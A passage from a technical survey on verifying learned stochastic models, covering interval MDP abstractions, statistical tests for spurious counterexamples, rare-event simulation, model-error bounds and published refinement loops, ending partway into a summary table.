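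The multi-interval model took almost six hours on the 3D unicycle with 37 noise cells and reached a gap of 0.740. With 65 or more noise cells, it exceeded the six-hour limit. The set-valued model is the better of the two, but its bounds can still be loose. In the third row, its guaranteed success probability averaged 0.707 over 100 randomly chosen regions, whereas about 91% of simulations succeeded.

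The 2026 method of Nazeri and colleagues reduces the number of probabilities instead. If the noise is independent across coordinates, the probability of landing in a grid cell is the product of one probability per coordinate. With n coordinates, each divided into κ intervals, an ordinary interval MDP stores up to 2κ²ⁿ bounds for each action, while the factored version stores 2nκⁿ⁺¹. Fewer probability intervals then have to hold at once, so each can be narrower at the same overall confidence.

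They compared it with the 2025 method on five benchmarks. The table shows the results for three of them, using 25,000 samples for each pair of abstract state and action. The percentages are guaranteed lower bounds on the probability of reaching the goal safely.

| System | Dimensions | Ordinary intervals | Factored | Memory, ordinary | Memory, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 89.27% | 90.84% | 162 MB | 35 MB |
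| Unicycle | 3 | 86.06% | 92.19% | 6,197 MB | 401 MB |
| Planar robot | 4 | out of memory | 86.84% | 80,202 MB | 3,393 MB |

With only 1,000 samples per pair, the guarantee for the unicycle rose from 0.09% to 26.80%. The planar robot has 810,000 regions and nine actions, so its result used about 180 billion samples, which a simulator or a learned model can supply but a physical robot can't. Even with that many samples, its guarantee allows a failure probability of up to 13.16%. Only one of the five benchmarks, a simple mass on a line with a guarantee of 99.70%, would meet a 5% threshold on failure.

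A single network with independent Gaussian noise in each coordinate satisfies the independence assumption, but an ensemble that samples a new network at every step generally doesn't, even if each of its networks does. When the networks disagree, the value of one coordinate is evidence of which network produced it, and therefore of what the other coordinates are likely to be. A verifier would have to build the factored bounds for each network separately and then combine them.

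## Judging spuriousness from sampled neural transitions

If an interval model's upper bound exceeds the threshold p and its lower bound does not, the verifier has a counterexample that may be spurious. The path test of Hermanns and colleagues cannot determine whether it is spurious for a neural network, because the test relies on all concrete versions of a path having the same probability. With Gaussian noise, every path passes the test, because the solver only checks whether some concrete run can follow the path, and a run can move from any state to any region.

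Suppose the state is a single number, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the vehicle crashes if the next state exceeds 4. Runs start in one known state, where the network's output is 1.8, but the same grid cell contains states with outputs up to 2.5. The crash probability is 1.4% from the start state and 6.7% from the worst state in the cell. The abstraction has to use 6.7%, which exceeds the 5% threshold. Any noise value above 2.2 leads from the start state to a crash, so the path is feasible. The path test would therefore count the path at its full abstract weight of 6.7% and report a real breach, although the true probability is 1.4%.

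### Three kinds of error

A verifier that samples an abstraction of a learned model can be wrong about the real system for three reasons. Write B̂ for the upper bound from the sampled abstraction, B for the bound that the same abstraction would give with exact probabilities, x_M for the learned model's crash probability and x_R for the real system's. Then

$$\hat B-x_R=\underbrace{(\hat B-B)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(B-x_M)}_{\text{abstraction error}}+\underbrace{(x_M-x_R)}_{\text{model error}}$$

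In the running example with both kinds of skid in one group, the sampled bound was 7.70%, the exact bound 7.06% and the learned model's probability 2.35%. Suppose the real vehicle crashes with probability 3%.

| Error | Size in percentage points | What reduces it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | +0.64 | more samples, tighter confidence intervals | splitting, which can make it worse |
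| Abstraction | +4.71 | splitting abstract states | more samples from the same states |
| Model | −0.65 | more or better training data, better training | splitting, more rollouts of the model |

A sound upper bound prevents the abstraction error from being negative, and the confidence level makes a negative sampling error rare. Model error can be positive or negative. Here it is negative because the learned model is safer than the real vehicle, so a correct proof about the model would give false reassurance about the vehicle.

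Rollouts of the learned model move through concrete states, so they avoid abstraction error. A test based on them only has to control sampling error.

### A test based on rollouts

*Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) presents a statistical test for spuriousness. The method learns a Markov chain from a system's logs and looks for a set of paths that breaches the threshold. It then runs the real system repeatedly to check whether its runs follow those paths often enough to breach it. The version below adapts this test to a neural network, with an interval MDP as the abstraction. It combines published parts and is not an established algorithm.

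1. Take the initial cell and the strategy from the counterexample. Keep the strategy's choice of actions and discard nature's choice of distributions.
2. Lift the strategy to concrete states. In a state s, it takes the action that the abstract strategy picks for the cell containing s. The learned model then supplies the distribution over next states. If the claim has a step limit, the rollout also has to track the remaining steps, because the action may depend on them.
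3. Choose one concrete start in the initial cell and draw n new rollouts from it.
4. Count the crashes and compute a confidence interval [l, u] for the crash probability.
5. If l > p, declare the strategy realizable. If u ≤ p, it does not breach the threshold from this start, and the counterexample is spurious if there is no other start. Otherwise the result is undecided.

Step 2 turns an abstract strategy into a concrete one as Hermanns and colleagues do. Discarding nature's choice is an adaptation, since their abstraction has exact probabilities. It is necessary because nature's choice of the worst distribution within the bounds represents the verifier's ignorance, and nothing in the learned model corresponds to that choice. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected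 Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the comparison in step 5 for general thresholds, with the answers yes, no and unknown, but using it to judge spuriousness is part of the synthesis.

Wang and colleagues count only runs that follow the counterexample's paths, whereas step 4 counts every crash. Crashes on unlisted paths contribute equally to a violation, so step 4 can confirm violations that the narrower count would miss. If a controller already fixes every action, nothing needs lifting, and the test directly estimates the crash probability of the resulting Markov chain.

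The verdict can depend on the choice of confidence interval. With a crash probability of 2.35%, the running example would produce about 24 crashes in 1,000 rollouts. The two-sided 95% interval from Hoeffding's inequality extends 4.3 percentage points either side, so its upper limit is 6.7% and the test is undecided at the threshold p = 5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data runs from about 1.5% to 3.6%, entirely below the threshold. Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar upper limit, 3.7%, with 235 crashes in 10,000 rollouts. The next table gives the verdicts for every possible number of crashes in 1,000 rollouts.

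| Crashes | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | below 5% | below 5% |
| 8 to 36 | undecided | below 5% |
| 37 to 64 | undecided | undecided |
| 65 to 92 | undecided | above 5% |
| 93 or more | above 5% | above 5% |

Budde and colleagues advise against using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate probabilities. It requires 18,445 runs for an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, while Clopper–Pearson requires at most 9,701, and fewer if the probability is close to 0 or 1. They also warn against the textbook interval based on the normal distribution, which contains the true value less often than its confidence level implies. If no rollout crashes, that interval contains only zero.

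### Adding rollouts until the answer is clear

If a result is undecided, drawing more rollouts and recomputing the interval until it lies on one side of p breaks the guarantee. A 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, and each recomputation adds another chance of error. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper–Pearson, are certain to exclude some true probabilities at some point if sampling continues forever. The paper also finds that most earlier work on learning MDPs from samples reuses its full confidence in every round, which invalidates the correctness proofs. Budde and colleagues found a similar problem in statistical model checkers. Of ten tools with a mode that samples until the estimate is precise enough,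 only two used a sound method by default.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error probability δ among the rounds. Round k can use δ/(k(k+1)), because

$$\frac{1}{1\cdot 2}+\frac{1}{2\cdot 3}+\frac{1}{3\cdot 4}+\dots=1$$

The probability that the interval misses the true value in any round is then at most δ. Suppose δ is 5%, the total number of rollouts doubles in each round, and the observed crash rate stays at 2.35%.

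| Round | Total rollouts | Permitted error | Hoeffding's upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.83% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.42% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 0.25% | 4.4% |

The test is conclusive in round 1 with Clopper–Pearson, rather than in round 4 as with Hoeffding's inequality, because the smaller error allowance raises the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 24 crashes only from 3.6% to about 3.7%.

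Halving the allowance in every round also keeps the total below δ, but Kueffner and colleagues prove that the intervals then no longer shrink to zero if every round adds the same number of samples. With Hoeffding's inequality and 1,000 new rollouts per round, the margin would never fall below 1.86 percentage points, so the test could never show that a true probability of 4% is below a threshold of 5%.

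A confidence sequence removes the need for rounds. It gives an interval after every rollout, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true value. Kueffner and colleagues construct one by testing each candidate probability q. Before each rollout, they predict its outcome from the earlier ones, and they multiply together the ratios between the predicted probability of what happened and its probability under q. If q is the true value, the expected value of this product is always 1, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality limits the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ to δ. They reject every q for which the product exceeds 1/δ. If the first prediction treats all crash probabilities as equally likely, the product after n rollouts with c crashes is

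$$M(q)=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{c}\,q^{c}(1-q)^{n-c}}$$

For 24 crashes in 1,000 rollouts and q = 5%, M is about 76. This exceeds 1/0.05 = 20, so the test can rule out q = 5% even if the verifier checked after every rollout. In experiments on MDPs with unknown probabilities, Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

Wang and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which only decides which side of the threshold the probability is on. The user sets a margin around p, for example from 4% to 6%. After each rollout, the test compares how probable the data are at the two ends:

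$$R=\frac{0.06^{c}\,(1-0.06)^{n-c}}{0.04^{c}\,(1-0.04)^{n-c}}$$

With error probabilities of 5% in both directions, the test decides "above" when R reaches 19 and "below" when R falls to 1/19. It needs about 270 rollouts on average if the true crash probability is 2.35%, and 140 are enough if no rollout crashes. However, it gives no useful guarantee when the true probability lies inside the margin. Budde and colleagues call the test sound only if the user accepts wrong answers there, so a strategy that crashes with probability 5.5% might pass as safe.

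The error bound of the test used by Wang and colleagues limits how often the test would wrongly report a counterexample for a system that satisfies the property. They state that when their method reports a counterexample, the bound limits the probability that the system satisfies the property. This claim is too strong, because that probability also depends on how plausible a violation was before the test.

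### Refuting is easier than clearing

A single start state and strategy with a probability above p are enough to refute a threshold property. If the lower confidence limit on that probability exceeds p, the learned model violates the property with the stated confidence, regardless of how loose the abstraction was or how the verifier found the strategy.

Calling a counterexample spurious makes a claim about every start in the initial cell. In the earlier cell, outputs range from 1.8 to 2.5, and the crash probability exceeds 5% for outputs above about 2.36. If runs may start anywhere in the cell and the outputs are spread evenly, a fifth of the cell produces those dangerous outputs. Ten randomly chosen starts would all miss that part with probability of about 10%. If the dangerous part were only 1% of the cell, they would all miss it with probability of about 90%.

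Drawing a new random start for each rollout would measure only the cell's average crash probability, which is 3.5%. Wang and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming a probability distribution over the initial states, such as a uniform one. That is right for a safety claim about a randomly chosen start, but it does not support a claim about all starts.

Gaussian noise sometimes makes it possible to cover a whole cell with finitely many starts. Two starts in the same cell take the same first action, and after the first step their runs differ only in where the noise has taken them. If the network's outputs for the two starts are a distance d apart and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, their crash probabilities differ by at most

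$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With σ = 1 and d = 0.035, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points. An upper limit of 3.6% at one start therefore clears every start whose output is within 0.035. A cell whose outputs span 0.7 needs ten such starts, each with a tenth of the permitted error and therefore more rollouts. This argument is also a synthesis and not part of a published spuriousness test. The number of starts grows exponentially with the dimension of the output, so it is practical only for small models or small initial cells.

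Rejecting one counterexample does not prove the property, because another strategy may still exceed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4% in the example where the driver can brake or steer. The abstraction's worst strategy brakes in E, with an upper bound of 7.06% on the crash probability. Lifted to the concrete model, this strategy brakes in both kinds of skid and crashes with probability 2.35%, so the counterexample is spurious. Steering in both kinds of skid gives 3.65%, also below the threshold. But the most dangerous concrete strategy brakes in severe skids and steers in mild ones, and it crashes with probability 4.12%. No strategy that treats E as a single state can produce this violation, so the verifier has to split E to find it.

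### Selection and repetition

Step 3 uses new rollouts because the old samples helped select the counterexample. The solver searches for the strategy with the highest crash probability, so it tends to pick actions whose sampled crash frequencies were too high by chance. Testing the strategy on the same samples would repeat the overestimate. Wang and colleagues include the earlier traces in their count, which exposes their test to this bias.

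*Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) analyses the same effect for randomly generated strategies. As the number of strategies grows, the highest estimate tends to 1 and the lowest to 0, whatever the true values are. Suppose 100 strategies each crash 5% of the time, and the verifier computes a 95% interval for each. Each interval has up to a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above 5%, so the chance that at least one does is up to 92%.

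To keep the overall error at α when testing M strategies, Legay and colleagues reduce the error of each test to

$$\alpha_M=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/M}$$

Testing 100 strategies with an overall error of 5% allows an error of 0.051% per test. *Lightweight Monte Carlo Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (2014) gives the corresponding sample size for estimates. For an accuracy of one percentage point, the correction raises it from 18,445 rollouts to about 41,300 for each strategy. Choosing a strategy with a few rollouts and then testing only that one on new data often takes fewer rollouts, and the test needs no correction for the choice.

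A refinement loop also runs many tests, one for each counterexample. The verifier can apply the same spending rule twice, first across counterexamples and then across the rounds of each test. Round k of the test for counterexample j may then use

$$\frac{\delta}{j(j+1)\,k(k+1)}$$

With δ = 5%, the third round for the fourth counterexample is allowed a 0.021% chance of error. The chance that any interval in the whole loop misses its true value is still at most 5%. The stricter limit adds relatively few rollouts, because the number required by Hoeffding's formula grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of error shrinks.

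### Rare crashes

Plain simulation becomes expensive when crashes are rare. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) explains that the number of runs must grow roughly in proportion to 1/x to keep the same relative error, where x is the probability of the event. For a relative error r at 95% confidence, the normal approximation gives

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,(1-x)}{x\,r^2}$$

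Estimating a crash probability of 0.0001 to within 10% takes about 3.8 million rollouts. Testing whether the probability is below a threshold can take fewer. For example, 30,000 rollouts without a crash are enough to conclude with one-sided 95% confidence that the probability is below 0.0001, but a crash-free run of that length is likely only if the true probability is well below 0.0001. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that exhaustive model checking does not slow down when events are rare. This favours abstractions whose intervals are computed from the network's weights instead of estimated from samples.

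Importance sampling changes the noise so that crashes happen more often, then weights each crash by how much less likely its noise was under the original distribution. Suppose a crash occurs if a standard Gaussian noise value exceeds 3.72, which has probability 0.0001. If the simulator shifts the mean of the noise to 3.72, half of the samples crash. About 1,600 weighted samples are then enough for the 10% accuracy that needs 3.8 million samples from the original distribution.

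Over many steps, the right shift depends on the state and is much harder to find. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns that some plausible choices perform much worse than plain simulation. If the altered noise rarely produces the most common kind of crash, most experiments miss it and underestimate the crash probability. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) notes that the error is difficult to bound formally without a guarantee that the altered model is perfect. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to weighted samples, so a small estimate from importance sampling is weak evidence that a counterexample is spurious.

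Importance splitting leaves the noise unchanged. It divides the path to a crash into levels and copies each run that reaches the next level. The copies then continue with independent noise, and each crash counts for less to compensate for the copying. In a coin-flipping example in *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), each success after a split counts as 1/7. If a run must pass four levels to crash and passes each with probability 10%, the crash probability is 0.0001. In the ideal case, where the chance of passing a level doesn't depend on where a run enters it, about 55,000 partial runs are enough to estimate this probability to within 10%.

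Splitting suits neural networks because all it needs from the model is the ability to restart from a stored state. It also needs an importance function, which estimates how close each state is to a crash. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) stresses that efficiency depends strongly on the levels at which runs split. The crash bounds that robust value iteration has already computed for each cell are a natural choice for this function. They may be too loose to guide the runs well, but a poor importance function makes a correctly weighted estimator less efficient without biasing it. Copies of one run share part of their history, so the verifier should repeat the whole experiment independently to measure the error.

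### Sampled bounds on model error

The verdicts so far concern the learned model. Transferring them to the real system requires a bound on how far the two differ. This difference can be measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model's distribution over next states is always within η of the real one by this measure, the crash probabilities over h steps differ by at most hη. If the model's crash probability over 100 steps is at most 3.6%, this bound guarantees that the real system meets a 5% threshold only if η is at most 0.014%.

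Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, estimate such an error from data. They train a neural network that encodes the states of an unknown environment as discrete codes, together with a small MDP over the codes and a simplified version of an existing policy. Their bound concerns discounted reachability, in which a crash after t steps counts as γ^t for a number γ below 1. Let L be the average total variation distance between the real distribution over next codes and the learned one, over the states that the policy visits in the long run. The discounted crash probabilities of the environment and the learned MDP then differ on average by at most

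$$\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$$

Estimating L directly would require many samples from the same state, which are not available in an unknown environment. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on L from a single run of T steps. At each step, they record 1 minus the probability that the learned MDP assigned to the code that came next, and they average these values. By their formula, about 33,400 steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 at 99.5% confidence. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent samples, but successive steps of one run usually depend on each other.

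In their experiments on five standard control tasks, the estimates of L mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.6. With γ = 0.99, even L = 0.2 gives a bound of 19.8 on the difference between two probabilities, which is uninformative because that difference can't exceed 1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most one percentage point would require L to be about 0.0001. Measuring L to that accuracy would take about 334 million steps by the same formula.

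Part of the problem is that the estimate counts real randomness as error. If two next codes are equally likely and the learned MDP predicts this perfectly, L is 0, but the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the true loss to often be lower than the estimate.

The bound also covers only the policy that produced the data. A counterexample's strategy may steer towards states that this policy rarely visits, where the average is a poor guide to the error. For a single state, the bound is inversely proportional to how often the policy visits it. The verifier would have to run the counterexample's strategy in the environment to measure the error in the states it reaches. Those runs could also test the crash probability directly, as Wang and colleagues do, if a crash is acceptable. Samari and colleagues use the term "direct" for methods that work from the system's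 data without a model. These methods avoid model error but still have to generalise from limited observations.

In the later *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange describes current estimates of abstraction error as conservative and often static. They assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has explored every state. In his example, a warehouse robot discovers a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts there. He proposes certificates that the agent updates as it collects data, with local error estimates that mark such a route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and does not provide an algorithm with a proven bound.

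*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) proves that histories with the same code lead to the same distribution of rewards and later abstract states, provided the networks are expressive enough and training reaches the global optimum of the training objective. The theorem does not bound the error when training stops short of that optimum, so a verifier would still have to measure the trained network's error from data.

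## Refinement loops tried on learned models

A full refinement loop would learn a stochastic model, abstract it, search for a property violation, check whether the violation is spurious, and split abstract states if it is. Published systems cover different parts of this loop. In several, the learned network is the controller and the environment model is already known.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

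In the newest result, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) prove that such a loop finishes in finite time if the abstraction meets a condition they call vanishing ambiguity. The algorithm they study abstracts a nonlinear stochastic system, computes a controller and refines the abstraction until the controller is provably close to optimal. Set-valued MDPs, which keep the exact probability of each noise cell, meet the condition, but interval MDPs come with no such guarantee.

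Probability intervals can give a loose bound that refining the grid does not tighten. Suppose a robot moves left or right on a fair coin toss and later crashes only if it went left. From any grid cell, the robot's possible positions after each outcome straddle two cells. All four cells then have the interval [0, 0.5], so the intervals allow all the probability to fall on the two left-hand cells, and the upper bound on a crash is 100%. If the moves never line up with the grid, halving every cell produces the same intervals, and the bound stays at 100% while the true probability is 50%. A set-valued MDP gives 50% without any refinement.

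Gaussian noise should cause less trouble. In one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1, suppose the network's outputs for a cell span a small width w. The widths of the probability intervals for all the next cells then add up to about 0.8w, however fine the grid of next cells is. This total approaches zero as the cells shrink, provided the enclosure of the network's outputs tightens with them.

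Recent work on language models focuses more on building Markov chains than on refining them. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor for language model agents that uses symbolic states defined with help from domain experts and estimates the transitions between them from recorded runs. In one household example, 31 of the 184 recorded transitions from the state where the agent is in the kitchen with the stove off lead to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%. If the transitions were independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would run from about 12% to 23%. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), the monitor accounts for such sampling error with bounds that hold with high probability. These bounds don't cover abstraction error. If the agent behaves differently when cooking than when cleaning, and the symbolic states don't include the task, more runs will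 not reveal the difference.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses no abstraction. A language model picks the action in each state of a known finite MDP, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and Storm computes the exact probability that a property holds. No counterexample can be spurious, but the method needs the model's choice in every state that matters for the property. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) also uses a Markov chain, written in PRISM's input language, but the chain represents the text that a language model produces.

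### Markov chains learned from logs

The most complete loop is an older one that Wang and colleagues built in 2016 for systems that produce logs but have no usable model. It learns a Markov chain rather than a neural network.

The loop starts with the predicates in the property itself, such as "the water tank is empty", and rewrites each log as a sequence of true and false values. It arranges these sequences in a tree, in which logs share a branch until they differ, and merges nodes whose recorded futures are similar. It calculates the transition probabilities from how often the logs follow each branch. PRISM then checks the chain. If the chain breaches the threshold, the loop extracts a path set and applies the statistical test from the previous section.

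To refine the abstraction after a spurious breach, Wang and colleagues compare each transition's probability in the learned chain with its frequency in the logs, which now include the runs from the test. They pick the transition whose probability the chain overstates most. They then divide the concrete states represented by its starting state into two sets, those from which the system made the transition and those from which it did not. They use a support vector machine, a standard classification method, to look for a linear inequality that separates the two sets, which becomes the next predicate. If no inequality is accurate enough, they try the next most overstated transition.

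For the Crowds protocol, one new predicate was enough. It compares a true-or-false variable, which shows whether a new run is about to start, with the number of runs left. This separates the last run from the earlier ones, which matters because an attacker who has seen nothing by then can no longer observe the sender twice.

Wang and colleagues also applied the loop to a water treatment plant whose logs record 25 sensors and 26 control variables. For safety, they used a simulator instead of the real plant, combining the plant's control software with equations for the water. The property limits the probability that the water level in the raw water tank gets too low. They set each threshold 20% above the true probability, which they estimated for the plant from long simulations. The circuit in the table is a redundant design, and its property concerns reliable operation.

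| System | True probability | Rounds | States learned | Learned chain | Same predicates, five times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds, largest | 8.6% | 2 | 6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Circuit, third setting | 27.0% | 2 | 6 | 14.6% | 22.9% |
| Water plant, first setting | 17.1% | 7 | 274 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Water plant, second setting | 13.9% | 12 | 930 | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Water plant, third setting | 33.3% | 20 | 974 | 22.7% | 30.0% |

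The loop reached the right verdict on every system. Two earlier learning algorithms without refinement failed on about half of them, and on the water plant they produced no model within two hours. A looser threshold led to a smaller model. In the water plant's second setting, raising it from 1.2 to 4 times the true probability reduced the chain from 930 states to 532.

In the last row, however, the learned chain understates the probability by more than ten percentage points. It would also have passed a threshold of 30%, which the simulator exceeds. The loop tests a breach against the real system but accepts a "safe" verdict from the chain untested, so it cannot catch a false "safe" verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict holds only if the learned model is correct, and they present the model for experts to examine. Most of the shortfall in the last row is sampling error,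 since five times the data brings the estimate to 30.0%.

A learned chain gives each abstract state its average behaviour, not its worst, so more data would not make the abstraction sound. In the running example, one in six runs in E is in a severe skid, and the average crash probability in E is 0.067. The learned chain would then reach bad with probability 2.35%, which is exactly right, and would need no refinement. But the average depends on how runs arrive in E. If a controller could steer towards severe skids, an average from ordinary runs would understate the danger.

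The statistical test that Wang and colleagues use gives no guarantee when the probability is within five percentage points of the threshold. In six of their 13 configurations, the true probability of a breach lies within this margin. The test may still have been reliable in those six, because it counts only runs that follow the counterexample's paths, and these can be much rarer than breaches overall.

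Applying the loop to a learned stochastic model would also require a different splitting step. Wang and colleagues assume that the logged variables determine what happens next. With Gaussian noise, the same concrete state can make the transition in one run and not in another, so it belongs to both the set of states that make the transition and the set that don't, and no inequality can separate the two sets. The classifier would have to predict the probability of the transition instead.

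### Counterexamples that retrain a network

*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) uses counterexamples to improve a controller. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, a strategy can depend only on observations, not the state. For example, a robot in a grid may detect an obstacle only when the obstacle is close. Finding the best strategy over an unlimited time is undecidable, but checking a given finite-memory strategy is easy because applying it to the POMDP gives a finite Markov chain.

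One refinement loop trains a recurrent network on example runs, extracts a strategy from its action probabilities for each observation, and checks the resulting chain. If the chain violates the requirement, the loop marks as critical every state whose probability of violating it is above a chosen limit. The counterexample is the set of decisions that can lead to a critical state. A linear program improves these decisions locally, new runs starting from the critical states provide training data, and the cycle repeats. Unlike a critical subsystem, this set does not prove a violation, because it can be non-empty even when the strategy meets the requirement.

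The chain contains every concrete state of a known POMDP, so no counterexample is spurious. The loop refines only the strategy. On a 4 × 4 grid with a moving obstacle, ten rounds took 23 seconds and produced a strategy that reaches the goal safely with probability 82%. PRISM-POMDP achieved 93% but took 1,035 seconds. Giving the strategy eight memory states raised the probability to 92% and the time to 85 seconds. PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on a 5 × 5 grid, while the learned strategy reached 95% on a 30 × 30 grid with 4,045,840 states in about seven hours. A 40 × 40 grid exceeded the time limit of almost 28 hours.

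The proof covers only the strategy that Carr and colleagues extract, not the network, which may give different outputs for the same input. In the follow-up *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) extract a finite-state controller with its own memory from the recurrent network. If the controller fails, they either change how much memory it has or retrain the network on the problem cases. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) presents the same cycle of extraction, verification, and refinement or retraining. Adding memory is a form of abstraction refinement, because each memory state of the controller stands for many internal states of the network. These papers apply the technique only to controllers, although a world model such as Dreamer also carries a recurrent summary of the past.

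### Neural controllers in a known environment

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) analyzes systems in which a neural network picks the action and the effect of each action is known exactly. The randomness comes from faults, which make an action "stick" and happen twice with probability 0.2. The method divides a box of states into smaller boxes so that the network always picks the same action within each one. It then uses interval arithmetic to enclose the states each action can lead to. The result is an ordinary MDP whose maximum crash probability is an upper bound on the true crash probability.

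Refinement splits the boxes of initial states whose upper bound is above the threshold and rebuilds the part of the MDP that starts there. It stops when no such box is left or when the boxes reach a minimum size. For a pendulum with two state variables and a limit of seven steps, the first abstraction had about 160,000 states. Fifty refinements increased this to 225,000 and showed that more starting regions were safe. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the abstraction had up to 75,000 states. The pendulum took roughly 50 minutes and the cart roughly 30.

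Bacci and Parker describe the approach as closest in spirit to game-based abstraction, but it computes only upper bounds and leaves lower bounds to future work. It can therefore prove safety but not confirm a breach. A simple exact test was feasible. From one concrete starting state, each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps allow at most 2^7 = 128 runs. Summing the probabilities of the runs that crash gives the exact crash probability, and one starting state with a probability above the threshold would prove a breach. The fault probabilities are also the same in every state, which is the condition the path test of Hermanns and colleagues requires.

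Two years later, Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned to networks that choose their actions at random. The probability of each action now varies within an abstract state, so the abstraction becomes an interval MDP. An integer program bounds the network's raw score for each action. To find the highest probability of an action, one combines its highest score with the lowest scores of the others. (The printed formula has 1 minus the lowest score. For two actions with scores of exactly 0, this gives an "upper bound" of 27% on a probability of 50%, so it is presumably a misprint.)

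Here the loop splits an abstract state when any action's probability varies by more than a limit φ within that state. To choose where to split, it samples 1,000 states, records the network's action probabilities and looks for the boundary that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Unlike the classifier of Wang and colleagues, this method can handle probabilities directly. But it ignores the crash probability when splitting, so it also refines regions that don't affect safety.

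The table shows results for a car following another over seven steps. With merging, the method reuses an earlier abstract state if it contains the new one.

| φ | Shape of abstract states | Merging | Abstract states | Upper bound on a crash | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rectangles | no | 8,395 | 17% | 64 min |
| 0.5 | octagons | no | 5,895 | 12% | 52 min |
| 0.33 | rectangles | no | 24,184 | 4.0% | 176 min |
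| 0.33 | octagons | no | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| 0.33 | octagons | yes | 6,394 | 7.8% | 60 min |

Only the abstractions in the third and fourth rows are fine enough to prove the 5% threshold. For a pendulum over six steps, the best bound was 5.7%. A smaller φ might have brought it below 5%, but the runs with smaller values exceeded the three-hour limit.

### Dynamics learned from data

When the dynamics themselves are learned, the method also has to decide how far to trust the model. One line of work uses Gaussian process regression, which fits a function to data and gives a measure of uncertainty at every point. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) relies on a theorem for each component f of the unknown dynamics. If μ is the fitted function and σ its uncertainty, then

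$$P\big(|\mu(x)-f(x)|\le\beta(\delta)\,\sigma(x)\ \text{for all } x\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The factor β depends on the noise, the amount of data and an upper bound on how irregular f is, and the user has to justify that bound. The method adds this error to the transition intervals, so its verdicts apply to the real system and not just the fitted function. In the single-action test systems, the next state is a deterministic function of the current one, and only the measurements are noisy. The resulting percentages therefore reflect confidence in the fit more than how often a run fails.

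This method uses a uniform grid, with refinement mentioned only as a possible extension. With 1,601 abstract states, bounding where each cell leads took 482 seconds, while checking the finished model took 0.2 seconds. A nonlinear system with two state variables needed 16,384 cells and 91.2 hours, most of it for the same bounding step. Splitting only the cells that affect the verdict would avoid much of this work. More data helps less as the learning error shrinks, and it can even loosen the bounds unless the search that computes them also becomes deeper.

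An earlier paper, *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (2021), learns only the unknown part of the dynamics and allows random noise in each step. Its formula for the upper bounds on transition probabilities is wrong. It should use the probability that at least one coordinate exceeds its error limit, but it uses the probability that all of them do. For two independent coordinates, each with a 1% chance of exceeding its limit, the correct probability is 1.99%, but the formula gives 0.01%. The 2022 theorem uses the correct expression.

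*Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis* (2023) replaces the plain Gaussian process with one that works on features from a neural network. It also builds an interval MDP, and it refines the grid with a strategy adapted from earlier work. Adams and colleagues study dynamics given by neural networks with Gaussian noise, which are the closest of these systems to the models that Chua and colleagues train. They compute a controller, use the results to decide where the grid should have smaller cells, build a finer abstraction, and repeat, without extracting a counterexample at any step.

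### Scale and guarantees

| System | What triggers refinement | Guarantee | State variables | Largest abstraction |
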